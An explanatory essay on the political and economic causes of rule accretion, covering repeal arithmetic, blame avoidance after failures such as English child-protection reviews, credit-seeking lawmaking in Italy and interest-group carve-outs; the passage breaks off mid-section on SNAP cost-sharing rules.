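# Political and economic explanations for why rule systems keep growing

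## What rule growth is and what could cause it

Laws, regulatory codes, company manuals and the rulebooks of online platforms tend to gain rules faster than they lose them. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have proposed many explanations, only some of which blame politicians, lobbyists or officials. The same question now comes up for the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave.

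The *rule stock* is all the rules in force in a system, counted by number or by length. *Accretion* is growth of the stock because people add more than they remove. A *rule* in the narrow sense is a command whose content is fixed before people act, such as a speed limit of 60. A *standard*, such as "drive reasonably", leaves a police officer or judge to decide afterwards what it required on that road in that weather. A *carve-out* is an exception written into a rule for a particular group or use. Changing a swimming pool's rule from "No running" to "No running, except for lifeguards" adds a carve-out, which makes the rule longer but leaves the number of rules the same.

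Rules are hard to count. In *Mozart and the Red Queen*, a law-review article on American regulation, Ruhl and Salzman (2003) define accretion as "the progressive increase in the number of discrete regulatory compliance requirements". To decide what counts as one requirement, they ask how specific an agency would have to be in court. The agency would have to name the day, the factory, the pollutant, the amount, and the numbered regulation that set a lower limit, not just say that the company broke the Clean Air Act. That numbered regulation counts as one requirement. The test is sensible, but Ruhl and Salzman knew of nobody who had used it to carry out the count.

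So researchers fall back on counting pages, words and sections, all of which can mislead. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, can get longer during deregulation because an agency needs a new rulemaking to repeal an old rule. A state can lower its rule count by merging sections of its code. Agencies that find formal rulemaking too slow issue guidance documents instead, which can look like rules under another name to the companies that receive them.

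### How much growth

The average legislative proposal in the European Union grew from about 1,000 words in the early 1990s to more than 4,000 in 2021, according to *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, a research review by Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach (2023). This figure measures the length of each proposal, so the stock of EU law could in principle shrink while it rose. The growth was also not steady. In *Policy complexity in the European Union, 1993 – today*, Hurka, Haag and Kaplaner (2021) found that the number of provisions per proposal stopped rising significantly once Jean-Claude Juncker took over the European Commission, possibly because he had set out to narrow the scope of new laws.

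Better numbers exist for the stock of rules itself. In *Measuring Law Over Time*, Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021) counted 43.9 million words in the code of US federal regulations at the end of 1998 and 84.3 million at the end of 2019. The number of structural pieces (parts, sections and so on) nearly doubled too, so the average piece stayed at roughly 31 words, and almost all of the growth came from having more pieces. German federal statutes grew by 54%, from 5.0 to 7.7 million words, while the number of pieces rose by only 27%, so nearly half of the growth came from longer pieces. A piece is not quite a rule, but these counts show that the volume of law can grow in different ways in different countries.

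The German totals also fell once, between 2005 and 2006, probably because parliament passed eight acts in 2006 to clear out old law. Dips like this are the exception. The political scientist Christoph Knill studied social and environmental policy in 25 countries and found that policies had accumulated in all of them, according to *When Policies Pile Up* (Goltings, 2026), written for the European Research Council.

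### Births, deaths and length

Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, describe accumulation as governments continually producing policies faster than they terminate them.

Suppose a system adds b rules a year and repeals a fraction d of its existing rules each year. If it has N rules, the net change over a year is b − dN. While N is small, the system repeals fewer rules than it adds, so it grows. As it grows, the same repeal rate removes more rules each year, until removals match additions at a ceiling of N = b/d.

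Take b = 100. If d is 2%, the ceiling is 5,000 rules, since 2% of 5,000 is 100 and a hundred rules leave each year as a hundred arrive. If d is 0.5%, the ceiling is 20,000. For a system that starts with no rules, the stock after t years is

N(t) = (b/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

and it reaches half its ceiling after (ln 2)/d years. That is about 35 years at the higher repeal rate and about 139 at the lower one.

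| Stock with b = 100 | d = 2% | d = 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 10 years | 906 | 975 |
| After 50 years | 3,161 | 4,424 |
| After 100 years | 4,323 | 7,869 |
| Ceiling | 5,000 | 20,000 |

After ten years, the system that repeals rules at four times the rate of the other is only 7% smaller. Anyone with only a decade of data would struggle to tell the two apart, and might well describe both as growing without limit. Arguments about the causes of rule growth are hard to settle partly because most data series are short compared with the time it takes for repeal rates to have a visible effect.

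Ruhl and Salzman compare a regulatory system to sand poured onto a tray. The pile grows until its edges reach the edges of the tray, after which sand falls off about as fast as it lands. They expected regulation to level off in the same way, and asked why it had not. The arithmetic allows a few explanations: the system may still be far below a very high ceiling, the number of rules added each year may keep rising, or the share repealed each year may keep falling. Additions can rise because existing rules call for further rules. If every hundred existing rules lead to three new ones a year while repeal removes only two, there is no ceiling.

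Since the 1970s American courts, Congress and presidents have made agencies justify new rules at length, with cost-benefit analyses and impact statements. Ruhl and Salzman think this is probably the most important brake on accretion, though at best it slows growth. But repealing a rule also requires a rulemaking, so the same demands can lower d along with b. If both fall by half, the ceiling stays the same and the system takes twice as long to reach it.

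Length per rule is a third quantity. Total text is the number of rules multiplied by their average length, so an agency can meet a cap on the number of rules and still add text by writing longer ones. Every explanation of rule growth has to work through how many rules are created, how many are removed, or how long they are.

### The baseline: new problems and public demand

The simplest explanation, which doesn't depend on any political failure, is that social change creates new problems and people ask for protection from them. Cars made people more mobile but also created road safety problems, and the internet brought cyberattacks as well as online shopping. When the US Supreme Court upheld local zoning in 1926, it reasoned that city life had been comparatively simple until recently, but that growing and more concentrated populations kept creating problems that called for new restrictions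 on land.

Even loosening the law can add rules. A country that bans prostitution needs little more than the ban, but once it treats prostitution as an ordinary service industry, it needs the licensing and workplace rules that other service industries have. Decriminalizing abortion has likewise come with detailed conditions on when and how it is legal. Hinterleitner and colleagues give both examples, and add that a government still has to make rules when it hands a task to private firms or markets, because somebody then has to monitor the firms and keep the markets competitive.

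Many of the people who ask for protection say that they dislike big government. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril noticed this among Americans in 1967, and polls have kept finding it. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors regulation, discusses a Pew Research Center survey in *What Does It Mean that the Public Overwhelmingly Supports Specific Types of Regulation*. In that survey, 52% said that government regulation of business usually does more harm than good, but between 70% and 89% wanted to keep or expand each of five specific kinds of regulation, including car safety. A later Pew survey found 56% calling government almost always wasteful and inefficient, and 58% calling regulation of business necessary. Gallup found that about a third of the Americans who say government is doing too much also say that business regulation is about right or too light.

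Polls like these probably overstate demand somewhat, since people can tell an interviewer they want safer cars without having to pay for them. Still, politicians face the same voters one subject at a time, and nobody votes on the total number of rules. A government that gives people what they ask for on cars, then on food, then on banks will end up with the large rulebook that many of them say they do not want.

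This baseline explains well why rules are created, but much less well why they remain. As Ruhl and Salzman point out, a more complex world may need more rules, but this does not explain why the old ones stay. Part of the reason may be that old problems also remain, such as those caused by cars. But some problems do disappear, and if public demand alone explained rule growth, the rules written for them should disappear at about the same pace. There is also some direct evidence that demand is only part of the explanation. *Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) compared environmental policy in 21 rich countries and found that public demand mattered, but less than close ties between organized interests and government.

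Hinterleitner and colleagues sort the proposed causes into four groups: demands from society; competition between politicians, who pass laws to look active; institutions that divide power and so force compromises; and processes inside bureaucracies. Their review is the best available overview of the literature, but it covers only democratic governments. For the rulebooks of companies and online platforms, possible causes of growth include fear of lawsuits and pressure from advertisers. Hinterleitner and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers rarely test the four groups against each other, and that how they combine is mostly unknown.

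### Why growth alone does not show waste

A rising page count does not necessarily mean rising waste. Ruhl and Salzman illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a law professor becomes the benevolent monarch of a tropical island and issues only perfect rules. Each rule is perfectly clear, has benefits greater than its costs, and does no favors for special interests. The monarch immediately repeals any rule that fails these tests. New problems still arise on the island, so the number of rules grows even though none of them is wasteful.

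The island's subjects must still find out what all the rules require and then comply, and Ruhl and Salzman argue that interactions between rules add a further burden. A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might conflict, although most never will. The monarch cannot fix the problem by deleting the bad rules, because there are none. The paper's title refers to Mozart because, in the film *Amadeus*, the emperor complains of too many notes and Mozart asks which few he has in mind.

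Whether interaction does much harm in practice is less certain. Ruhl and Salzman cite a survey from the 1990s in which two-thirds of corporate lawyers believed their company had broken environmental law within the past year, and nearly 70% thought full compliance impossible. This fits their theory, but a modest number of badly written rules could also explain it, and they only suspect a link to accretion.

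In research on organizations, *red tape* means rules that aren't needed to govern the situation at hand. Leisha DeHart-Davis, a scholar of public management, coined *green tape* for rules that work. From a study of city employees, she concluded that a rule is more likely to work if it is written down, following it serves its purpose, it controls neither too much nor too little, managers apply it consistently, and the people affected understand what it is for. In the UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations*, she maintains that the vast majority of organizational rules do work, and compares them to a laptop's operating system, which people notice only when it fails. If she is right about what people notice, the rules they complain about are a badly biased sample, and an increase in complaints is poor evidence that the average rule has got worse.

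A word count can't show whether a rule meets any of her conditions. Hinterleitner and colleagues accept that, across their field, aggregate figures make it hard to tell how much of a rule stock a government could abolish without damage. Adam and colleagues go further and treat much of the growth as progress, doubting that many people would want to live under the environmental policy of the 1950s. They worry instead about the capacity to implement rules. Legislators get credit for passing a measure, but local officials have to carry it out, often without extra staff. A worthwhile rule can then go unenforced, or take an inspector away from an older rule that mattered more. Rule growth can therefore do harm even where every rule is green tape, and showing that rules are wasteful requires separate evidence.

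### What each cause predicts

| Proposed cause | Acts mainly on | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New problems and public demand | Births | New rules follow problems that worry the public, and old rules go when the problem does. |
| Blame after failures | Births | New rules come in bursts after visible disasters, even where the underlying risk has not changed. |
| Organized groups seeking exceptions | Length, births | Carve-outs pile up where well-organized interests have close access to the people who write the rules. |
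| Difficulty of repeal | Deaths | Rules outlive their purpose, and do so longest where many people can block a change. |
| Economics of precision | Births, length | Detailed rules replace standards where the same situation comes up often, and standards survive where it is rare. |
| Evasion | Births, length | New provisions follow newly discovered loopholes, most of all where evasion pays well. |
| Rules that call for further rules | Births | The number of new rules each year depends on how many rules already exist. |
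| Staff interests | Births, deaths | Rule output tracks the number of people whose job is rules more closely than it tracks the number of problems. |
| Fear of lawsuits | Births, length | Company manuals are longest where employers expect to have to defend themselves in court. |
| Pressure from advertisers | Births | Platforms that live on advertising tighten their rules after advertisers threaten to leave, and platforms that live on subscriptions do so less. |

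## Blame and credit after visible failures

Visible failures often lead to new rules. For example, a child dies at home even though social workers had visited the family. Journalists and opposition politicians ask who should have prevented it, and the minister appoints someone to lead an inquiry. The team reviews what the social workers did, finds a step that nobody took, and recommends making it compulsory. The ministry then adds it to the guidance. Train crashes, bank failures and incidents with AI systems can lead to new rules in the same way.

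When a child's death leads to an inquiry, each stage of the official response favors adding rules. The inquiry team studies a single case and knows how it ended, so it can nearly always find a step that would have helped. It doesn't have to find the staff time that the step will take in thousands of other cases. A minister who rejects a recommendation will look reckless if another child dies in a similar way.

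### Why a new rule pays

Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians want to avoid blame for unpopular actions more than they want credit for popular ones. He traced this to a *negativity bias* among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Suppose that giving social workers more discretion would prevent two child deaths a year and cause one, a net saving of one life. If the minister loses three units of public support for each death caused and gains one for each death prevented, the change leaves the minister one unit worse off, which is a reason to keep the restrictive rule. In practice the ratio is probably worse than three to one, because nobody can name the children who would otherwise have died.

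It is hard to blame anyone for the work a rule creates. English authorities received 607,000 referrals to children's social care in 2009/10. A new form that takes 15 minutes per referral would use up about 152,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 90 full-time staff. Ten such forms would take about 900 full-time staff. If each form came out of a different inquiry, no one decided that forms should take up that much time, so journalists have no one to question about the total.

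Rules also protect the people who have to follow them. Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, led a review of English child protection that began in 2010. Its first report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, observed that following rules can feel less risky to staff than taking personal responsibility for a judgment. A social worker who followed the procedure can show that to a manager, an inquiry or a court, so some of the demand for rules comes from staff themselves.

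### Where rule-writing fits among ways of avoiding blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood sorts blame-avoidance strategies into three types, which Markus Hinterleitner sets out in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*. Agency strategies move responsibility to somebody else, for instance by giving a task to a lower-level body. Policy strategies change what the government does, or how it decides, so there is less to blame it for. Presentational strategies try to change how people see the event, by playing it down or blaming a subordinate.

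A rule written before anything has gone wrong is mostly a policy strategy. A formula that raises pensions with inflation spares politicians a yearly decision that would anger someone. A detailed procedure similarly protects officials, who can point out that anyone following it would have made the same decision. But a rule can also be an agency strategy if it determines who else has to sign. According to Hinterleitner and Sager's *Anticipatory and Reactive Forms of Blame Avoidance*, officials who grant early parole to dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to back them up.

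Ministers have fewer options after a failure. Hinterleitner argues that a quick policy change during a controversy lacks credibility, so ministers rely on presentation, such as launching inquiries and proposing symbolic reforms. A rule announced a week after a disaster therefore mainly shows that the minister is acting, while one introduced a year later and backed by an inquiry also gives the minister some protection from blame if another disaster happens.

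Hinterleitner and Sager point out that an official who has delegated a decision, or made it less visible, can't easily claim credit when it turns out well. They expect officials to accept this drawback most readily in fields prone to crisis, where blame is the bigger worry.

### Dangerous dogs

Dog attacks are a good test because they are small events that can dominate the news. In *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, Lodge and Hood (2002) compared dangerous-dog policies across several Western European states, then examined Germany and the United Kingdom more closely. They found that, under the right political conditions, a single bite can confront policymakers with a "forced choice". A dog-bite crisis may temporarily remove the usual obstacles to new policy, but national institutions still shaped what governments did.

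Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act took effect in August 1991, after widely reported attacks. The High Court later called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute", according to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025), an article by a barrister who teaches policing. Parliament amended the act in 1997 and 2014 to make it clearer and more consistent, and it remains in force.

Germany also legislated after an attack, in which two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in a Hamburg schoolyard in June 2000. The debate was already months old. Time's *Anger Unleashed* reported that a Rottweiler had killed a woman that March, and that officials from all 16 states had met the interior minister about dangerous dogs in May. The boy's death probably affected the timing of the laws more than the idea for them. Haupt (2006), in *Who Let the Dangerous Dogs Out*, calls the states' legislation hasty. The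 Federal Constitutional Court later upheld a federal ban on importing dangerous dogs but struck down a ban on breeding them, along with part of a new section of the criminal code.

North American governments have also banned particular dog breeds after bites. In *Panic Policy Making*, Brisbin and Hunter (2015) ask whether "panic policymaking" can explain why those bans passed. Any answer has to account for places where a dog bit someone and no ban followed, because a researcher who studies only attacks that were followed by bans will naturally conclude that attacks produce bans.

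Strong public pressure may also be less common than the famous cases suggest. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied six British systems for regulating risks and found that only three had come under substantial pressure to become more open. Organizations in those three responded in varied ways, but the overall pattern fitted a mixture of two ideas. One is that organizations respond to outside pressure according to their own internal logic, and the other is that they respond in stages, with preventing blame as a main concern. Although three systems is a small number, the study is decent evidence that organizations under pressure try to prevent blame. It doesn't show that they do so by adding rules, because Hood and Rothstein studied openness rather than numbers of rules.

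### Child protection in England

English child protection is the best-documented case of rule growth after tragedies. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) reported that the main guidance for the agencies involved, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, had become 55 times longer than its 1974 predecessor. That is a doubling about every six years. Staff told Munro that the guidance was now too long to use.

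Munro identified several ways in which child deaths led to more rules. When a child dies or is seriously injured and abuse may have played a part, a local board holds a Serious Case Review, and these reviews tended to recommend more regulations and procedures. High-profile deaths also made professionals across the system anxious, so they referred more families to social services. She traced all this to a false hope of eliminating risk, which led governments to respond to each problem with more prescriptive rules.

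Munro thought heavily prescriptive rules could make child protection worse by lowering job satisfaction, so that more social workers go off sick or leave. The rest take on bigger caseloads and have less time for each family, and children get worse help. If worse help also means more deaths, those deaths lead to another inquiry and more rules. Munro drew these effects as a diagram of reinforcing loops, but it has no quantities, so it can't show how strong the loops are.

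Her report also contains the best evidence that blame explains only part of the 55-fold increase. She found that the guidance grew mainly because its authors had added advice on good practice. Some of that advice may itself have been defensive, since a ministry that has published good practice can say that it told everyone what to do. The subject of the guidance also widened. Parton (2011), in *The increasing length and complexity of central government guidance about child abuse*, traces how official concern moved from "non-accidental injury" to "child abuse" and then to "safeguarding and promoting the welfare of children". A document about children's welfare in general has to cover more than one about suspicious injuries.

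The government accepted Munro's diagnosis. In the Department for Education's *A child-centred system* (2011), the children's minister, Tim Loughton, wrote that individual tragedies had prompted inquiries and that rulebooks had expanded in response. Munro's review, unlike its predecessors, was not an immediate response to a specific crisis, and Loughton said this was why it recommended fewer rules. He may be right, but this is one review, and its timing was also unusual because the new coalition government already wanted to hand more decisions to local bodies. A review with the same terms under a centralizing government might have come out differently.

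### Crises and the ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that wars and depressions work like a ratchet on the size of American government. In an emergency the government takes on new powers. When the emergency ends it gives up only some of them, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. During the Second World War, for example, the United States began withholding income tax from ordinary wages and introduced rent controls. Employers still withhold the tax, and some New York apartments are still under rent control. Higgs also noticed that governments in a crisis prefer commands, such as price controls and conscription, to higher taxes, partly because commands hide the cost. This fits the idea that governments receive little blame for the burden their rules impose.

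The survival of some crisis rules is weak evidence for a special ratchet, because ordinary slow repeal would also leave survivors. If a crisis adds 500 rules to a system that repeals 2% of its rules each year, about 409 of them will remain ten years later, even if officials treat them like any other rule. If such a crisis comes every 20 years, the system will eventually carry about 1,250 extra rules on average.

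Higgs thought that a crisis changes what people believe government may do, which should make crisis powers harder to remove than other rules, and new ones easier to add. A direct test of whether crisis powers are harder to remove would be to compare emergency rules with other rules from the same period and field, and see whether the emergency rules last longer.

### Passing laws to look competent

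Politicians also pass laws when nothing has gone wrong, hoping to get credit. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) models how this can produce too many laws even when voters are perfectly rational.

Each politician in the model has one reform and chooses whether to pass it. Competent politicians have a good reform with probability p and a bad one otherwise, while incompetent politicians always have a bad one. Voters can't judge a reform until the bureaucracy implements it, which happens before the end of the term with probability η. An incompetent politician who passes a reform is therefore gambling that it won't be implemented in time, in which case voters take it as a sign of competence. If it is implemented in time, voters learn that it was bad.

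When η is high the gamble isn't worth it, and incompetent politicians do nothing. Below a threshold they start to bluff. If a share π of politicians is competent, incompetent ones pass their reforms with probability

σ = p − p(1 − p)η / [(1 − π)(1 − pη)]

When p and π both equal one half, the threshold for η is two-thirds. Incompetent politicians pass a bad reform one time in six at η = 0.5 and about one time in three at η = 0.3, where nearly 40% of all the reforms that pass are bad. At η = 0.3, voters are right to prefer a politician whose reform is still waiting for implementation over one who passed nothing, because the first has about a 61% chance of being competent and the second about 43%.

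η falls when terms are shorter, because officials have less time, and when there is a backlog of earlier reforms. This gives the model two stable states. In the "Weberian" state, named after the sociologist Max Weber, officials work quickly and incompetent politicians stay quiet. In the "Kafkaesque" state, the backlog is so long that incompetent politicians can bluff safely, which keeps the backlog long. A temporary shock can permanently move a country from the first state to the second. Even a short period of very competent government can do this, by passing so many good reforms at once that officials fall behind.

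In this model, repealing a reform before officials implement it can't improve anyone's reputation, because voters never find out whether the reform was useless.

Gratton and colleagues used Italy as a test case, analyzing 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016. Until the end of the Cold War, the Christian Democrats led every governing coalition, partly because the Communists, the second-largest party, could not govern in a NATO country. Only one parliament ended early during the First Republic, but after that stability collapsed, three of the first six in the Second Republic lasted exactly two years, the minimum for members to qualify for a pension. Parliament's output rose from 261,000 words a quarter to 475,000, and references to other laws roughly doubled, from about 6 to 12 per thousand words. Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and the creation of the European single market, but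 its politics stayed stable, and its output of law shows no statistically detectable break.

The evidence on individual members of parliament comes closer to the mechanism. Gratton and colleagues measured competence by earnings, adjusted for factors such as age and region. In the short parliaments, less competent members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws, and their chance of re-election was 8 to 9 percentage points above average. Bills also brought members a very small increase in press attention. On the day parliament first discussed a member's bill, mentions of that member on the front page of *Corriere della Sera*, a leading newspaper, rose by almost 0.03, or about three extra mentions per hundred bills.

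Earnings are a debatable measure of competence, since a good teacher earns less than a mediocre lawyer. But they do predict relevant outcomes, as lower-earning members' bills became law less often, and those that did tended to be worse drafted. The national rise in average length, from 3.7 to 12.8 pages per law, is harder to interpret because it happened partly because weak governments packed unrelated matters into one law to face fewer risky votes. That part of the increase is an effect of instability, not of incompetent politicians trying to look able.

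Claudio Michelacci, one of the study's authors, told the American Economic Association that politicians in Western democracies generally behave as if they were always campaigning, and pass laws to give the impression of fixing problems. The data support this for Italy. But the stock of German federal statutes also grew, without any surge in political instability, so politicians' short horizons may explain why Italian lawmaking sped up but not why law accumulates in stable countries too. *Testing theories of policy growth*, which compared 21 countries, found that electoral competition had no effect, although one would expect it to matter if credit-seeking were a general cause.

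### Learning, delegation and doing nothing

A rule that follows a failure may simply be a good idea. Munro, though she criticized prescription, wrote in her first report that all the reforms had been reactions to serious defects in practice. For example, ministers set deadlines for assessing children because of legitimate concern that cases were drifting. The deadlines then led staff and inspectors to pay too much attention to meeting them and too little to the quality of the assessments. This looks like a sincere but only partly successful attempt to fix a problem, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of blame.

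Publicity can also draw attention to a long-standing problem that deserves it. After a series of dog attacks in New Zealand, 1News (2026) published an analysis arguing that the attacks were not unusual, but that the public was right to worry because the problem was persistent. A law passed after such headlines might still be overdue.

Blame can also prevent rules. Most of the blame-avoidance strategies Weaver listed in 1986, such as keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat or passing the buck, don't require a new rule. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) argued that when American politicians concentrate on attacking each other, the usual result is stalemate. A legislature worried about blame may also choose a vague standard over a precise rule, because an instruction to "take reasonable care" leaves others to decide what that means and to take the blame if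 they are wrong.

When politicians shift blame to public managers, they may only move the rule-writing into the agencies. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a study by Nielsen and Moynihan, which found that elected officials become more willing to hold public managers responsible when they see data showing poor performance, but not when the data show good performance. Managers who face this blame have good reason to write procedures for their own staff. A count of statutes would miss those procedures and make it look as though blame had produced no new rules.

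Dodging blame does not always help politicians. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Politicians may therefore overestimate what they gain from defensive rules, though a mistaken fear of blame would lead them to make just as many as a justified one.

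To separate learning from blame avoidance, a researcher could compare failures that did similar harm but got different amounts of news coverage, perhaps because one happened during an election or a war. The failures should lead to similar rules if lawmakers are learning, but the more widely covered one should lead to more rules if they are avoiding blame. The researcher could also look at whether ministries evaluate the new rules a few years later. A ministry that wanted to prevent deaths has a reason to check whether a new procedure prevented any, and to drop it if it didn't, while a ministry that wanted to avoid blame has nothing to gain from checking.

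A study of how often blame leads to inaction has to start with a list of failures, including those after which nobody did anything, rather than a list of rules. It should count rules at every level, from statutes to office manuals. Credit-seeking, unlike blame, should show up in quiet years as well as after disasters, and most of all when voters can't see the results before the next election.

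## Organized groups and the demand for exceptions

Unlike rules that follow a disaster, many exceptions pass when hardly anyone is watching, because a few people want them badly and nobody else has much reason to object. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose an exemption from a pollution rule would be worth $5 million to each of ten firms and would cost 100 million people 50 cents each. If one firm spends $1 million on lobbyists and so raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, its expected gain is $1.5 million, which makes lobbying worthwhile even if the other nine pay nothing. A citizen who wanted to stop the exemption would have to find out about it, work out what it did and write to a representative, all to save 50 cents. So only the firms lobby, and the same would happen if the exemption cost each citizen $2,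 although the public would then lose $200 million and the firms would still gain only $50 million.

The firms have trouble organizing too, because each would like the others to pay for the lobbyists. Ten firms can usually solve this problem, because one firm's stake is large enough to justify acting alone. If 10,000 small firms stood to gain $5,000 each, none would hire a lobbyist alone. Olson's logic therefore predicts exceptions for small groups with a lot at stake and for larger groups that have already organized for some other reason, but not for every business interest.

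### What politicians get in return

George Stigler applied this kind of reasoning to regulation in 1971. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes, campaign money and jobs for party members. An industry might want a subsidy, fixed prices, limits on a rival product or, best of all, a barrier against new competitors. Subsidies are less attractive because newcomers can claim a share of them. An exception can also work as a barrier. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that a grandfather clause exempting existing firms from a new requirement leaves only new firms to bear its cost.

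Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that American states in the 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers depended on trucks, and tighter ones where railroads ran short routes and so competed directly with trucks. He also found that larger occupations tended to get licensing laws earlier, though he called these results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese note that both patterns also fit a public-interest explanation. States with long rail routes may have fewer people, so heavy trucks endanger fewer of them, and licensing may have come first where the most customers needed protection.

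Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976. In his version, politicians want support from every group, so they rarely give one industry everything it asks for. Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, compares Stigler's legislature to a grocery store and Peltzman's to an auction house, where competing groups bid for favorable rules. Peltzman's version better explains why rules get long. A rule that gave one industry a whole market could be short, but a politician who gives each extra benefit to the group that offers the most support in return ends up with separate terms for many groups.

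Stigler's version also does not easily explain why, from the late 1970s, the United States stopped controlling prices and entry in airlines, trucking and several other industries, since he thought industries wanted exactly that kind of regulation. Yet the rulebooks kept growing. Mahoney attributes this partly to changes inside Congress. Until about 1970, powerful committee chairs held their posts by seniority and could keep long-term bargains with an industry. Reforms then weakened the chairs and multiplied the subcommittees, and more numerous and complex rules about how firms do business largely replaced the old controls. This plausibly explains the timing, but consumer and environmental movements were also demanding new rules in those years, often against the wishes of industry.

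### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined a White House body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew quite a lot. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries sometimes worried he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because they make money when legal sellers have to close. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reason in public, and an outsider who hears only that reason can't easily tell how much of the support came from each group.

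Yandle also says that regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone over rules with exceptions, because simple rules are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. If he is right, most carve-outs begin outside the agency, such as with a legislator who expects regulators to remember the industries and workers in his area.

Taxi regulation shows how a rule made for a good public reason can become a valuable private asset. Passengers get into a stranger's car, often in a city they don't know, with little idea what a fair price is. Kay (2004) argues in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that once a government regulates taxis to protect passengers, there is always pressure to extend the rules.

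Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each permit lets its owner earn $60,000 a year more than in an open market. At an interest rate of 5%, the permit is worth $1.2 million. The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber* reports that New York's permits, called medallions, eventually reached that price. The first owner, who got the permit cheaply, makes a fortune by selling it for $1.2 million. The buyer's extra $60,000 a year only equals 5% interest on that price, so the buyer is no better off than any other investor, but would lose $1.2 million if the city lifted the limit.

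Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in 1975. Holcombe (2019) explains in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* that the price of the asset absorbs the future gains, so later owners earn only a normal return from an inefficient policy. They still have a strong reason to defend the policy, which is one source of resistance to repeal. The same applies to an exemption from a rule if someone buys a factory at a price that assumes the exemption will last.

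Buyers may have been less innocent than this suggests. According to a calculation published by the Cato Institute, medallion prices at one time matched the value of about 20 years of income followed by none. Buyers had apparently allowed for the risk that the city would change its policy, so part of their later loss came from a risk that the lower price had compensated them for taking.

### Veto points as toll booths

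A *veto point* is a stage at which someone can block a proposal or demand something in return for letting it pass. The political scientist Steven Teles argues that veto points in the United States mostly make laws more complicated rather than reducing their number. In *Kludgeocracy* (2012), he compares them to toll booths, where the person in charge usually lets traffic through after collecting a toll.

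Some legislators demand local spending in exchange for letting a bill through, which costs money but needn't complicate the rest of the law. Teles worries more about legislators who insist that a reform leave their favorite existing program alone, because the new program then has to be added on top of the old one. Party leaders also pack as much as they can into each bill that has a chance of passing, because it is hard to get anything past so many legislators.

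The Affordable Care Act, the American health care reform of 2010, had to get through five committees in Congress and needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Steven Teles pointed out in a RealClearPolicy interview, *Steven Teles Explains "Kludgeocracy"* (2012), that needing 60 votes instead of 51 gives nine more senators the chance to ask for a special deal.

Ben Nelson of Nebraska provided the 60th vote in December 2009. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the federal government would cover Nebraska's share of the cost of expanding Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, while other states would have to help pay for theirs. Nebraska's share came to $100 million over ten years. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Nebraska would pay $15 million to $20 million less in fees. Mutual of Omaha, another Nebraska insurer, and all other companies selling Medigap policies, which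 top up older people's public insurance, would be exempt from a new tax on those policies.

Each of these provisions needed its own text, so the deal fits Teles's account fairly well. It fits a story about lobbyists less well, since Nelson's spokesman said the senator had been holding out for a compromise on abortion, not for money, and Blue Cross said it had never asked for the break.

The Medicaid deal also shows where Olson's logic can fail. Its $100 million cost, spread over roughly 300 million other Americans, comes to about 33 cents each over ten years. By Olson's logic, that is too little for anyone to object, yet the deal became notorious as the "Cornhusker kickback". Republicans were already organized against the bill and had good reason to publicize its worst parts, so opposition didn't depend on people organizing over 33 cents. Nebraska's own governor said that all states should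 get the same treatment. Big Think reported that Nelson then asked for the deal's removal, saying he wanted all states protected. Congress dropped it in March 2010.

Most exceptions never get that much attention. Teles cites research by Mark Smith that found that companies are most likely to get their way when an issue is out of public view. Teles thinks this is why companies prefer benefits hidden in the tax code to open subsidies.

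Exceptions and special programs can also create the groups that later defend them. Half a century ago, conservatives in Congress could not stop federal funding for schools, so they insisted on splitting it into many small programs, which they expected to grow less than a single large one. According to Teles, each program instead attracted a group of supporters, and these groups have made the system almost impossible to simplify.

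### How one exception leads to another

An exception needs text specifying who qualifies, what they are excused from and for how long. One example is in the 2025 budget law, which made American states pay part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food benefit. The basic rule sets a state's share by its payment error rate, which measures how accurately it pays out the benefit. A state below 6% pays nothing, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). Above that, a state pays 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefits, with the top share starting at an error rate of 10%.

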